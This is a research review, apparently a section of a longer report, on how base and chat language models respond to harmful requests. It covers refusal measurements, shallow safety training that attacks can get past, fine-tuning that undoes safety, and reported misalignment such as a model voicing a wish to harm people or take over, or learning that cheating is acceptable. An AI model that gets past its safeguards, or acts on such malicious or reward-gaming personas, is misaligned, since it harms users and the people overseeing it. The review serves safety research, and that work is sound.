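A later paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), measured harm at several stages of reinforcement learning that started directly from a base model with 52 billion parameters. The researchers sampled 256 replies to each of 64 prompts chosen from earlier attacks, and a model trained on crowdworkers' ratings scored the replies from 0 to 4. The model trained only for helpfulness became more harmful as training went on, while models trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness became less harmful. In a separate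 test, crowdworkers compared replies from different models, and the helpful-only model's harmlessness rating also fell later in training. The researchers thought this was probably because the model was becoming more willing to help with dangerous tasks.

This is the most direct early evidence that instruction training alone can raise the potential for misuse, because it compares a base model with helpful-only models trained from it. However, the 64 prompts were hand-picked and the score came from a model trained on crowdworkers' judgments of harm, so the result is much better evidence for the direction of the change than for its size.

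The same paper introduced a method for training refusal with far less human labour. A helpful-only model answered harmful prompts, then criticised and rewrote its answers using a set of written principles. The team fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers, then applied reinforcement learning in which a model instead of a person judged which of two replies was less harmful. The resulting assistant almost always explained its objection instead of giving a stock refusal, and crowdworkers rated it less harmful than models trained on human judgements of harm. A model could therefore be trained to refuse with a smaller loss of helpfulness than earlier results had suggested.

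Training against harm does not always conflict with helpfulness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) reports that reward models trained only on harmlessness performed best overall. They also beat models trained on helpfulness in tests designed to catch answers that look helpful but are misleading or imprecise. They did worse where a proper answer was better than a refusal. The two aims conflict most when a user's actual goal is harmful, which is the case that matters for misuse.

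### What the raters could judge

Nearly all the measures in these experiments depended on ordinary people's judgments of what is offensive or harmful, which varied from person to person and with the instructions they were given. In the first of the two Anthropic training studies, researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, when guessing would give 50%. For *Constitutional AI*, the team told workers to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one, and the measured gap in harmlessness between the helpful-only model and the one trained to be both helpful and harmless was much smaller than in the earlier study. The team attributed this mainly to the new instructions.

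Technical requests were even harder to rate. Ganguli and colleagues could not tell whether workers who asked how to make weapons or drugs knew enough to judge the answers, and they proposed bringing in specialist organisations. They tried asking workers how actionable the replies were, but found no clear pattern in the ratings and did not report them. In one published conversation, the RLHF model went along with a harmful request for a while, made up information, and finally refused. A worker could reasonably call that a successful attack even though the user had learned nothing. The workers never asked for malicious code, although the models had been trained partly on Python.

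Anthropic's original base models had at most 52 billion parameters and learned from 400 billion tokens, about a fifteenth of the largest pretraining run for Olmo 3. Even when they complied with a harmful request, they would often have been unable to give correct technical instructions. These experiments could therefore detect a change in how often a model complied, but they had little chance of detecting a change in how much practical help it gave.

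## The simulator account of base models, 2022–2026

The experiments of 2019 to 2022 showed that a single base model could write a polite answer, an insult or a list of further questions, depending on the text that came before. In September 2022, a writer using the name janus offered an explanation in the online essay "Simulators". Janus compared a base model to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling rock and a hunting animal but don't have the animal's goals. A base model can likewise produce the words of a doctor, a conspiracy theorist or a fictional villain without having their aims. Janus called the model a simulator and the characters simulacra, though later work often calls the characters personas.

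The way base models learn gives this view some support. Pretraining never rewards the model for the effects of its own generated text, so it does little to encourage the model to develop aims. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) assume that a pure predictor makes each prediction as good as possible, without choosing early words to make later ones easier to predict. They agree with janus that people can steer such a predictor towards very different ends. But they treat the pure predictor as only one hypothesis about what pretraining produces. Others include a loose collection of rules of thumb and a deceptive agent trying to gain power.

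Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, illustrate the idea with the game of twenty questions. A person who has thought of an object sticks with it until the end, but a language model playing the same part usually has no fixed object. It gives answers that fit the earlier ones, and if the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits those answers. Its character is just as unsettled at the start of a conversation, and each new line makes some characters more likely and others less.

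On this view, a base model has no "true authentic voice". Threats or abuse from a model are evidence that it can imitate people who write such things, not that it has a hidden agenda. But Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that the difference between really acting and playing a part starts to look moot once the output has real effects. In cases of misuse, correct instructions for a crime are equally dangerous whether or not the model wrote them in character.

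### Prompts as evidence about a source

Probability theory gives a more exact version of the account. Let x be the text so far, y a possible continuation, and s a possible source of the text, meaning both who wrote it and what kind of document it comes from. Then

p(y | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) · p(y | x, s).

The first factor is the probability of each source given the text so far, and the second is the probability that the source would continue with y. The output is a random draw from this weighted mixture. Hubinger and colleagues describe prompting similarly, as telling the model that a piece of text exists and letting it infer what circumstances probably produced it. The equation holds for any probability distribution over sources and texts, so no experiment could refute it. Experiments can, however, test the claim that language models learn to infer sources and use them to predict text.

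In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) tested this claim on an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of statements, a third believed another, and the rest believed both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small language model on 10,000 short articles with no author labels. Of the articles the model wrote, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second and 36% only the third. A simple classifier could identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the model's internal state halfway through an article. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for the first type, it wrote that type's statements 89% of the time.

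Models trained on real text infer who wrote it much less cleanly, but the author a prompt implies still affects their accuracy. Andreas describes an experiment by Lin, Hilton and Evans, who asked a model questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. About 38% of answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt described a careful, truthful author, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave information about the questions, so the model must have had more correct information than its ordinary answers showed.

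As a harmless example of how the weights work, suppose the prompt is only the question "Why is it warmer in summer than in winter?" and the model gives weight to three sources. The numbers are invented.

| Source | Weight | Likely continuation | Chance of a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | 50% | Replies from strangers, some of whom think the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer | 60% |
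| Exam paper | 30% | The number of marks, then the next question | 10% |
| Novel | 20% | A tired father tells his daughter to go to sleep | 5% |

The overall chance of a correct explanation is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 34%. If the same question appears under the heading of an examiner's answer sheet, nearly all the weight moves to a source that almost always gives the correct explanation (the tilt of the Earth's axis). The model has the same information about astronomy in both cases.

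A prompt that describes an excellent answer may not produce one. Hubinger and colleagues prompted a post-trained version of GPT-3 with the title of a paper offering a full solution to AI alignment. The model wrote that no single solution exists, which is how a real paper with that title would probably begin. When they changed the title to that of a technical report from a named research group, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. They could not tell whether this was the model's best attempt or only a prediction of a paper that makes the claim. They also warn that a prompt for something remarkable may lead the model to predict fiction or a joke.

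### Predictions for direct harmful requests

A harmful request on its own gives little evidence of its source. On the web, the same words could open a forum thread or appear in a crime novel, a news report or a list of questions for testing chatbots. Forum users might answer, joke or tell the person to get help. The novel might move on to another scene, and the list would continue with another question. A transcript of a conversation with an AI assistant may well continue with a refusal. The simulator account therefore predicts a mixture of help, refusal, scolding and irrelevant text, and small changes in wording could shift the proportions considerably. Refusals should be more common in base models trained on recent web text, because it contains more assistant transcripts. Researchers have since measured refusals in base models.

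On this account, much of the help will also be poor, because the quality of an answer depends on the implied writer. Someone who answers a stranger's question about a dangerous procedure is probably not an expert, and experts have good reasons not to publish such answers. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar limit on useful work: a model that predicts only what people today might write won't show abilities that no one today plausibly has, even if the model has them. If, for example, a third of the probability goes to writers willing to help, and half of their answers are correct, about one output in six will be usable, even if the model has enough information to be right every time. A user could sample many outputs and keep the best, but someone who needs the instructions may be unable to tell which one is correct.

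Under the simulator account, the gap between what a model could write and what it does write should be smaller for harms that depend on style, because the likely author of a propaganda article is fairly good at propaganda. GPT-3's strong results with propaganda fit this expectation.

Earlier findings fit the simulator account better than two other views of base models. One view is that a base model is an assistant without the habit of refusing, in which case it would give its best answer nearly every time. The other is that it has malicious aims of its own, in which case it might turn harmless requests to harmful ends. GPT-3's answers about QAnon, for instance, depended on whether the preceding text was conspiratorial. However, such results were already public when janus wrote the essay, so the account did not predict them.

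The predicted mixture also depends on the sampling temperature, since low temperatures can almost completely hide the less likely sources. Hubinger and colleagues found that base GPT-3 tended to repeat itself or reproduce memorised passages at a temperature of zero, so testing a base model only at that setting could lead researchers to badly underestimate the range of its output.

A more general weakness is that nobody can directly observe how much weight a model gives each possible source. Once an output is known, one can nearly always think of a source that would have written it. The account is therefore easier to test on how outputs change than on any single completion. For example, one can check whether answers become more accurate when there is evidence of a more expert writer.

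### The persona selection model

In February 2026, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic extended the account to post-trained assistants. In their persona selection model, a base model has learned a distribution over personas, including many possible versions of "the Assistant", the character who replies to the user in a dialogue. The Assistant could be helpful, rude or manipulative. The base model's alignment prior is the mix of good and bad conduct it predicts for such a character.

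Post-training then acts as evidence about which version is the right one. When a developer trains the model to give reply y to message x, versions of the Assistant that would have given that reply gain weight and the others lose it:

p(persona | x, y) ∝ p(persona) · p(y | x, persona).

After many such examples, most of the probability is on a fairly narrow range of personas. If the developer chose the examples well, these personas are knowledgeable, polite and unwilling to help with serious harm.

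On the simulator account, post-training has two opposite effects on harmful requests. The model simulates a more expert writer instead of a typical forum user, which makes any answer better, but that writer is also more likely to refuse. A helpful-only model has the expertise without the refusals, so it should be more useful for misuse than the base model it came from. This agrees with Anthropic's 2022 finding that a model became more harmful as it was trained only to be helpful.

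Marks and colleagues do not claim that the persona explains everything about an assistant or stays the same in every context. They accept that post-training can teach new skills. For example, Claude must learn Anthropic's format for operating software tools during post-training, because no persona in the pretraining data would have known it.

Some of the best evidence for the persona selection model comes from training that had unexpectedly broad effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure code for simple programming tasks, and it began to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. A model trained to use archaic names for birds wrote that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The persona selection model explains both results by the sort of person who would write the training examples. Someone who slips security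 flaws into a customer's code may well be malicious, and someone who uses old bird names may well live in an earlier century. When the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code did not make the model broadly malicious, because writing it only showed that the writer was following instructions.

One objection is that the theory could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model trained on it might have become careless instead of malicious. But the theory requires only that malicious writers become more likely than before, even if they remain a minority. The objection is also weaker for the bird-name result, since few people today use such names. Still, correctly predicting new results would be more convincing than explaining old ones.

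Other evidence comes from studies of models' internal workings. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly influenced this kind of broad misconduct and also appeared when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Lu and colleagues (2025) found that a direction in models' internal states that separates the Assistant from other characters already exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers detect emotion equally well from the internal states of base and instruction-trained models; post-training reorganises this information but does not create it.

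Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased, because patterns that survive from pretraining may be easier for researchers to interpret, and so to find, than new ones. In experiments by Minder and colleagues (2025), under 1% of patterns appeared only after post-training, but these often concerned behaviour specific to assistants, including refusal. Part of the mechanism for refusing may therefore come from post-training, even if most of the Assistant's character comes from pretraining.

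Assistants also make mistakes that no ordinary persona would make. A model that is good at mathematics may state that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, or contradict itself twice about whether 3 + 5 = 8. Marks and colleagues compare this to an author who wants to write a brilliant character but gets the facts wrong. The explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute because it can account for any strange behaviour as poor imitation.

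### Whether anything besides the persona drives behaviour

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in a finished model. At one extreme of the views they describe, the model is an alien creature, nicknamed a shoggoth after a monster in horror fiction, that plays the Assistant for its own reasons and could stop. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a program and has no goals of its own. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas. Such a mechanism could pursue an aim that none of the personas has, such as keeping users engaged.

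Their own tests gave mixed evidence. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as part of a data file, much as a base model might. This counts against the idea of a creature that pursues its own goals everywhere. But another test found the Assistant's preferences outside the Assistant's replies. The researchers wrote an unfinished user message in which the user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid. In one version, the model continued the message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The pattern held across many versions, while the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

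Post-trained models also strongly resist writing some extremely harmful text when the prompt is not a dialogue, so post-training has changed more than the Assistant character's replies. Supporters of the operating-system view can say that the Assistant's traits have spread to the model's other predictions, and supporters of the shoggoth view can say that the model itself has acquired preferences. These tests do not show which explanation is right.

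### Heavier reinforcement learning

The balance could change as developers use more reinforcement learning. Neural networks have learned chess and Go at a superhuman level without human examples, so goal-directed behaviour can develop with no personas to draw on. Marks and colleagues reply that a language model can already imitate people with goals flexibly, and that training will probably adapt this ability before it builds a new one. Research on how much post-training adds is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their pretraining data, while Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

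Marks and colleagues' impression is that their theory did not become less useful as developers greatly expanded post-training during 2025, but they did not measure this and think the theory could still become much less useful. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that persona selection has been successful but calls persona theory an incomplete model of present and future AI.

*RL creates split personas* makes a more specific objection, that a model may learn to adopt whichever persona earns the most reward in each setting. If some training tasks reward cheating, the model may learn both that cheating is acceptable in general and that it is acceptable in tasks like these. If other training then cancels much of the general lesson but leaves part of the narrower one, the model could behave well in conversation and badly in complex programming tasks. Further alignment training might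 never fully correct this while the faulty tasks remain. By the same reasoning, refusals learned in conversation might not carry over to long technical jobs.

The post reports no new experiments, and it acknowledges a rival explanation, in which a single persona learns to work out what the grader will reward. It still describes behaviour in terms of personas, so it amends the theory more than it rejects it. Marks and colleagues had already allowed for an Assistant that varies with context.

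Base models have not been through this reinforcement learning, so the objection does not apply to them directly. Midtraining is a bigger complication, because instruction data makes an assistant's reply a much more likely continuation of any bare request. A base model that answers bare questions as readily as the Qwen2.5 models answered mathematics questions might respond to a harmful request much as an assistant would, with fewer of the jokes, scoldings and changes of subject expected from a model trained only on web text.

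## Direct harmful requests to open-weight base models, 2023–2024

The simulator account predicts that a base model will respond to a bare harmful request with a mixture of help, refusal and irrelevant text. This became easier to test in 2023, when Meta published Llama 2 as both a base model and a chat version. Mistral and Google released similar pairs. The two models in a pair share their pretraining, so differences in their output come from post-training. Researchers can run both on their own machines with the same settings and no filters. They can also give both models the same text and compare the probabilities each model assigns to possible next tokens.

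### Llama 2 and Gemma

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B with their chat versions. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of misuse. GPT-4 rated every output from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The harmfulness rate was 68.6% for the Llama base model and 0% for its chat version. For Gemma, the rates were 85.4% and 2.1%.

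Repeated runs gave nearly the same figures, so random variation in sampling explains very little of the gap. But the gap shows only the net effect of instruction training and refusal training. The paper does not describe how the team presented the instructions to the base models, though the high rates suggest a format that invited an answer, such as a dialogue. The rates may not apply to other base models or formats, since another test found that base models refused 48% of harmful requests.

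### Refusal in the first few words

The chat models' refusals were formulaic. The Llama chat model began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma chat model began 96.7% with "I am unable". To see how a base model would continue from such an opening, Qi and colleagues supplied a few words of refusal and let the base model write the rest.

| Opening of the answer | Llama-2-7B base, harmfulness rate | Gemma-7B base, harmfulness rate |
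|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

When their replies began with the longest of these openings, the base models were about as safe as the chat versions, although nobody had trained them to refuse. They had learned in pretraining that, in ordinary writing, someone who says "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely goes on to do what they were asked. The result fits the simulator account well, since the opening is strong evidence about what sort of speaker is replying. The result also means a developer can make a model refuse by making such openings much more likely.

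To find out whether safety training had worked this way, the team measured how far each chat model's predictions differed from its base model's at every point in an answer. They used Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P and Q are two sets of probabilities for the next token t, then

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ P(t) · log( P(t) / Q(t) ).

The result is zero when P and Q are identical, and large when P gives high probability to tokens that are unlikely under Q. Suppose a chat model gives a 95% chance to a word that begins a refusal, and its base model gives that word 10%. If we group all other words together, the divergence is about 2.0 (using natural logarithms). If the chat model later gives some word a 60% chance and the base model gives it 55%, the divergence is only about 0.005.

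Qi and colleagues compared how the base and chat versions of Llama and Gemma predicted each token of a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. In both model families, the two versions' predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens than later on. The chat model was very unlikely to start the harmful answer, but once given the start, its predictions were close to those of the base model.

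The probability of a whole answer shows why a change at the start can be enough. For a request x and a harmful answer with tokens h₁, h₂, …, hₙ,

p(h₁, …, hₙ | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂, …, hₙ | x, h₁).

If training lowers the first factor to almost zero, the whole answer becomes very unlikely, even if the second factor is unchanged from the base model. The model then looks very safe in tests with ordinary requests.

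Post-training provides little signal for changing the second factor. People who write example responses don't normally start to help with a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never produces the later parts of a harmful answer, so it receives almost no penalty for them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that a base model's tendency to continue an answer consistently, once the context contains enough of it, also weakens the training signal at later positions. The first training step therefore leaves the later predictions close to the base model's, which weakens the signal for the next step as well.

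Some of the decline in divergence is unrelated to safety. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, found a similar decline in answers to a mostly harmless set of instructions. As an answer gets longer, its earlier words increasingly determine what comes next, so any two competent models tend to make similar predictions. The KL curve alone is therefore weaker evidence of shallow safety training than it first appears. The experiment with supplied refusals strengthens the case by showing that changing a few words is enough to make a base model's answers safe.

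This kind of safety training acted mainly on the start of an answer. It worked very well on direct requests, but Qi and colleagues found that several known attacks succeeded by getting the model past its usual refusal.

### Later attempts to train more deeply

Qi and colleagues also tried to extend the effect further into the answer. They trained the Llama chat model further on 256 harmful requests, using example answers that begin to comply and then turn into refusals. The model's later predictions moved much further from the base model's, and it resisted the attacks considerably better. It lost little of its usefulness, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But people with access to the parameters could still undo much of the protection by training the model on harmful examples.

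Other researchers have since reported effects well beyond the opening words of an answer, even with a standard training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, the average suppression was 3.3 with a standard method of preference training and 9.0 with the paper's own method, which also made models more resistant to attack.

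*SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a method for models that reason before they answer, kept the divergence high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general ones. The paper measures divergence from a "base model", but since the method is for reasoning models, this may well be the reasoning model before the new safety training. If so, the divergence measures how much one stage of training changed the model, whereas Qi and colleagues made their comparison with a pretrained model.

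*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains a model to assess a request before deciding whether to answer. The difference between the aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. The paper still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but it cites a source from 2024 for this. All these papers test research methods, so they show that deeper safety training is possible but are poor evidence of how deep it goes in the chat models that large companies released in 2025 and 2026.

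### Instruction-following without instruction training

The refusal experiment showed that base models could already continue a refusal. Research on mostly harmless tasks suggests that they can also do much of what an assistant does when it follows instructions.

Lin and colleagues had chat models answer 1,000 instructions, then checked how the corresponding base models ranked each token of the answers. For Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the chat model's token was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. In three pairs of models, only 5% to 7% of tokens fell outside the top three. These were mostly greetings, linking words, disclaimers and words used in refusals. The base model would usually have chosen the same informative words as the chat model. In one answer about the Chihuahua, it would also have chosen the breed's name and most of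 the details about its size.

But the base model was given the chat model's answer up to that point, which indicated what kind of text to continue. High agreement here does not mean that it would have written a similar answer on its own. A few changed tokens can also matter a great deal, since a single word at the start can determine whether the model helps or refuses.

Better evidence comes from *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which trained Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 good answers with the instructions removed, so the training never showed how instructions and answers go together. Another model then compared its output with that of a version trained on both instructions and answers. The answer-only version won 43.3% of the comparisons, where 50% would mean equal quality, while the original base model won 2.4%.

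This training didn't show the model which answer belonged to which instruction, so it must already have learned this in pretraining. In a further test that supports this explanation, the base model assigned a higher probability to the correct answer to an instruction than to a good answer to a different one 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-trained version. The base model could match answers to instructions, but it assigned other kinds of continuation a higher probability than any answer.

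A version of Llama trained only to write poems also improved at following general instructions, winning about 23% of its comparisons, although one trained only on chess games did no better than the base model. Llama's pretraining data is not public and may include instruction data, which could explain these results. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data. Training on answers alone raised its win rate from 4.7% to 43.7%.

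An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, found much the same with human judges, who rated answers to 805 instructions. The judges accepted 5% of the base Llama-3.1-8B model's answers, 97% after it was trained on answers alone, and 99% after it was trained on instructions and answers together. The gap between the two training methods was wider with two other sets of training data, where the judges accepted 87% after training on answers alone and 93% to 96% after training on both.

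An and colleagues also mixed refusals into the answers, each explaining the policy behind it, without showing the model any of the harmful requests. If the training included enough refusals, the models refused unsafe requests nearly as often as models trained on both the requests and the refusals. They could apparently recognise which requests a policy covered without having seen examples. The ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones therefore seems to come largely from pretraining, like the ability to follow instructions.

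Post-training is still useful. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) found that developers' post-trained models usually did better than base models given a few example conversations. Lin and colleagues had reported that a strong base model prompted this way could match or beat its chat version, but the 2024 paper tested the method on more models and a standard set of tasks. The gap was widest on follow-up questions. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 out of 10 on the first question and 5.04 on the second, compared with 8.96 and 9.03 for the finished GPT-4. This may be partly because the examples contained no follow-up questions, since adding some improved the results for two smaller models.

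### The quality of direct answers

Lin and colleagues also tested base models without example conversations in the prompt, using only a simple format that marked where the answer should begin. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary instructions, and ChatGPT scored the safety of the answers to 200 harmful ones, all on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Llama-2-7B base | Llama-2-7B chat | Llama-2-70B base | Llama-2-70B chat |
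|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 3.05 | 4.10 | 3.70 | 4.50 |
| Factual accuracy | 3.14 | 4.26 | 3.78 | 4.54 |
| Depth | 2.69 | 3.91 | 3.19 | 4.28 |
| Safety | 1.57 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 5.00 |

The base models' answers were mediocre and particularly lacked depth. The larger base model did better on every measure of quality, but its safety score was slightly lower. If this pattern holds more widely, larger base models will be more useful to people who misuse them, even if the models are no more likely to help. However, the quality scores come from ordinary instructions, and the base models might do better or worse on dangerous technical subjects.

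The 5% acceptance rate in An and colleagues' study makes base models look much worse. Their raters had to reject answers with repeated statements or unrelated material, which are common when a base model answers a question and then keeps writing. A person looking for information could ignore the extra text. An and colleagues also generated answers by always taking the most likely next token, which tends to make base models repeat themselves. Zhao and colleagues found that suitable sampling settings alone brought the base version of a Mistral model to 6.61 out of 10 on first questions, compared with 8.06 for the developer's post-trained version. Base models' poor direct answers therefore result partly from how people run them.

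Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* that base models' difficulty in following instructions does not reliably prevent misuse. The results on harmless tasks support this conclusion, since small changes can bring out an ability the model already has.

### Errors in scoring harmfulness

The 68.6% and 85.4% rates also depend on what GPT-4 counted as harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers that test models for harmful output and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. The team then applied eight evaluators from these papers to the same 1,040 replies from two chat models under attack. One of the researchers judged 4.2% of one model's replies and 5.0% of the other's to be harmful. The evaluators' figures ranged from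 1.9% to 7.7%, and two evaluators disagreed about which model was less safe.

Some evaluators treat any reply that is not a refusal as harmful. A method that only searches for refusal phrases labeled 27 replies harmful that the human judge did not, including jokes that could not plausibly have hurt anyone. The error would be larger for base models, whose replies are often neither refusals nor help. Searching for refusal phrases can also miss harmful replies. An and colleagues found that some replies begin with a refusal or a warning and then give the harmful information anyway, and that a judge model given simple instructions handled such replies poorly.

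Safety classifiers can mistake incoherent text for harmful text. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained several models on tasks such as multiple-choice questions. Some then answered safety questions with a single letter, and Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. Measured harmfulness tended to rise as a model's output became less coherent. The paper uses "base model" to mean a chat model before this extra training, so its figures don't measure the harmfulness of pretrained models. But pretrained models also produce incoherent text, and the same classifier could easily misjudge it.

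Wrong answers are harder to detect, and the human judge in Wan and colleagues' study counted instructions for weapons or hacking as harmful even if the steps would not work. This label measures whether a model engaged with the request more than whether its answer was useful. It probably exaggerates the danger of base models more than that of chat models that comply, because base models are less accurate, at least on ordinary questions.

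By contrast, the strict cutoff that Qi and colleagues used tends to lower the measured rate of harmful replies. When Wan and colleagues applied two cutoffs to the same 1-to-5 ratings, 4.6% of replies counted as harmful with a cutoff of 3, but only 1.3% with a cutoff of 5. A looser cutoff might therefore have raised the base models' rates above 68.6% and 85.4%.

The supplied refusals partly check GPT-4's scoring. GPT-4 gave top scores to most of the base models' ordinary answers but to very few that began with a refusal, so it was not marking everything a base model wrote as harmful. It may have missed some answers that began with a refusal and then complied. The large gap between the base and chat models is very unlikely to be a scoring error. The rates are good evidence that these base models would often try to help with a harmful request. They are much weaker evidence that the help was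 useful, because GPT-4 only read the answers and nobody tested whether the instructions in them would work.

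## Base models that refuse, 2024–2026

When Qi and colleagues supplied an opening such as "I apologize", the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma went on to refuse. Some base models write such an opening themselves. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a September 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of three base models on 100 harmful requests. The models were Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion) and Meta's LLaMA 1 (7 billion). On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests, while their chat versions refused 90%.

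The researchers presented each request as a user's message to an assistant, which makes a reply the likely continuation. Vicuna, the chat version of LLaMA 1, normally also receives a short description of a helpful and polite assistant. The researchers left out this description when testing the LLaMA base model because it could have caused refusals by itself.

According to *Base LLMs refuse too*, base and chat models both refused 3% of harmless requests. The base models were 16 times as likely to refuse a harmful request as a harmless one, so their refusals were not random. This agrees with An and colleagues' evidence that the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones comes largely from pretraining.

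### What the refusal count leaves out

Out of 100 harmful requests, the base models on average failed to refuse 52 and the chat models failed to refuse 10. Post-training therefore reduced non-refusals by 42, or about four-fifths. The base models did not necessarily help five times as often, because a response that wasn't a refusal could be a harmful answer, nonsense, a change of subject or a copy of the request, which LLaMA 1 sometimes produced. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it began with a common phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". This method misses refusals in unusual wording, so the base models may have refused more than 48% of the requests.

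The share of replies that don't refuse can be much larger than the share that help. Under one attack on a small post-trained model, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, found no refusal phrase in 90% of replies, but a judge model rated only 21% as complying. These proportions may differ for base models. Suppose, hypothetically, that a quarter of the base models' 52 responses and eight of the chat models' ten were real answers. The base models would then have answered 13 requests and the chat models 8, a much smaller gap than 52 to 10.

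The researchers also had the models choose the most likely token at every step, so each request had only one possible response. Suppose a refusal has a 40% chance and many other openings share the remaining 60%. A model will refuse every time if it always takes the most likely opening, but only 40% of the time if it samples at a temperature of 1. If some other opening is slightly more likely than a refusal, a model that always takes the most likely opening will never refuse. The 48% figure could therefore be well above or below the rate with ordinary sampling.

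Qi and colleagues' results suggest that the refusal rate also depends on the model and the prompt. Assuming that none of the responses they rated as harmful was a refusal, the Llama 2 and Gemma base models they tested refused at most about 31% and 15% of requests. LLaMA 1, an older model, refused about half of the requests in the 2024 test. The researchers who ran that test warn that small changes to a prompt can greatly alter a base model's output, and advise against giving much weight to the exact percentages.

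### Where the refusals come from

One possible source of these refusals is chatbot transcripts. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted many of their conversations with it online, including its refusals. Google and Alibaba trained Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 after that date, and many of these base models' refusals closely resembled a chat model's.

LLaMA 1 shows that a base model can refuse without training on chatbot transcripts. Meta collected all of the model's web text before ChatGPT came out. Other sources, such as books and code, made up less than a tenth of the data and were unlikely to contain chatbot refusals. LLaMA 1 still refused about half of the harmful requests. Its refusals were often short and blunt, whereas Vicuna gave long moral explanations. Transcripts may explain the polished wording of refusals from newer base models, but some of the difference in style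 could be because LLaMA 1 was a weaker model.

Ordinary human refusals are a simpler explanation. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers guessed that base models refuse so often because people online frequently say they can't help and don't know how to. LLaMA 1 often gave "incompetent refusals" of this kind, saying it did not understand or could not do the task. Another commenter pointed out that assistants commonly turn down harmful instructions, so a refusal is a reasonable prediction for any text in which an assistant receives one, which is what one would expect from the simulator account.

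A check reported in the comments supports this explanation. Pythia, a base model with 12 billion parameters, was trained on the Pile, a public dataset that predates ChatGPT. It refused 13% of harmful requests and often wrote nonsense. When the description of a helpful and polite assistant came before the request, it refused all of them, though many of its refusals were of the incompetent kind. The rise from 13% to 100% suggests that a base model's refusals depend strongly on the character that the prompt implies. It is only weak evidence that Pythia recognised harm, because the model may have refused many harmless requests under that description too.

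Pythia also differs from the other models in ability and training data, so the difference between 13% and 48% does not measure the effect of chatbot transcripts. LLaMA 1 had no such transcripts either, and its rate was far higher than Pythia's.

Several readers objected that newer "base models" are not pure predictors of internet text. Lawrence Chan noted that developers may filter the pretraining data or add synthetic text, and the researchers added this to the post as a limitation, crediting him. Google reports that it filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to make harmful output less likely. Alibaba reports that it used earlier Qwen models to help filter the data for Qwen2, the successor to the Qwen model in the test, and to generate some of it.

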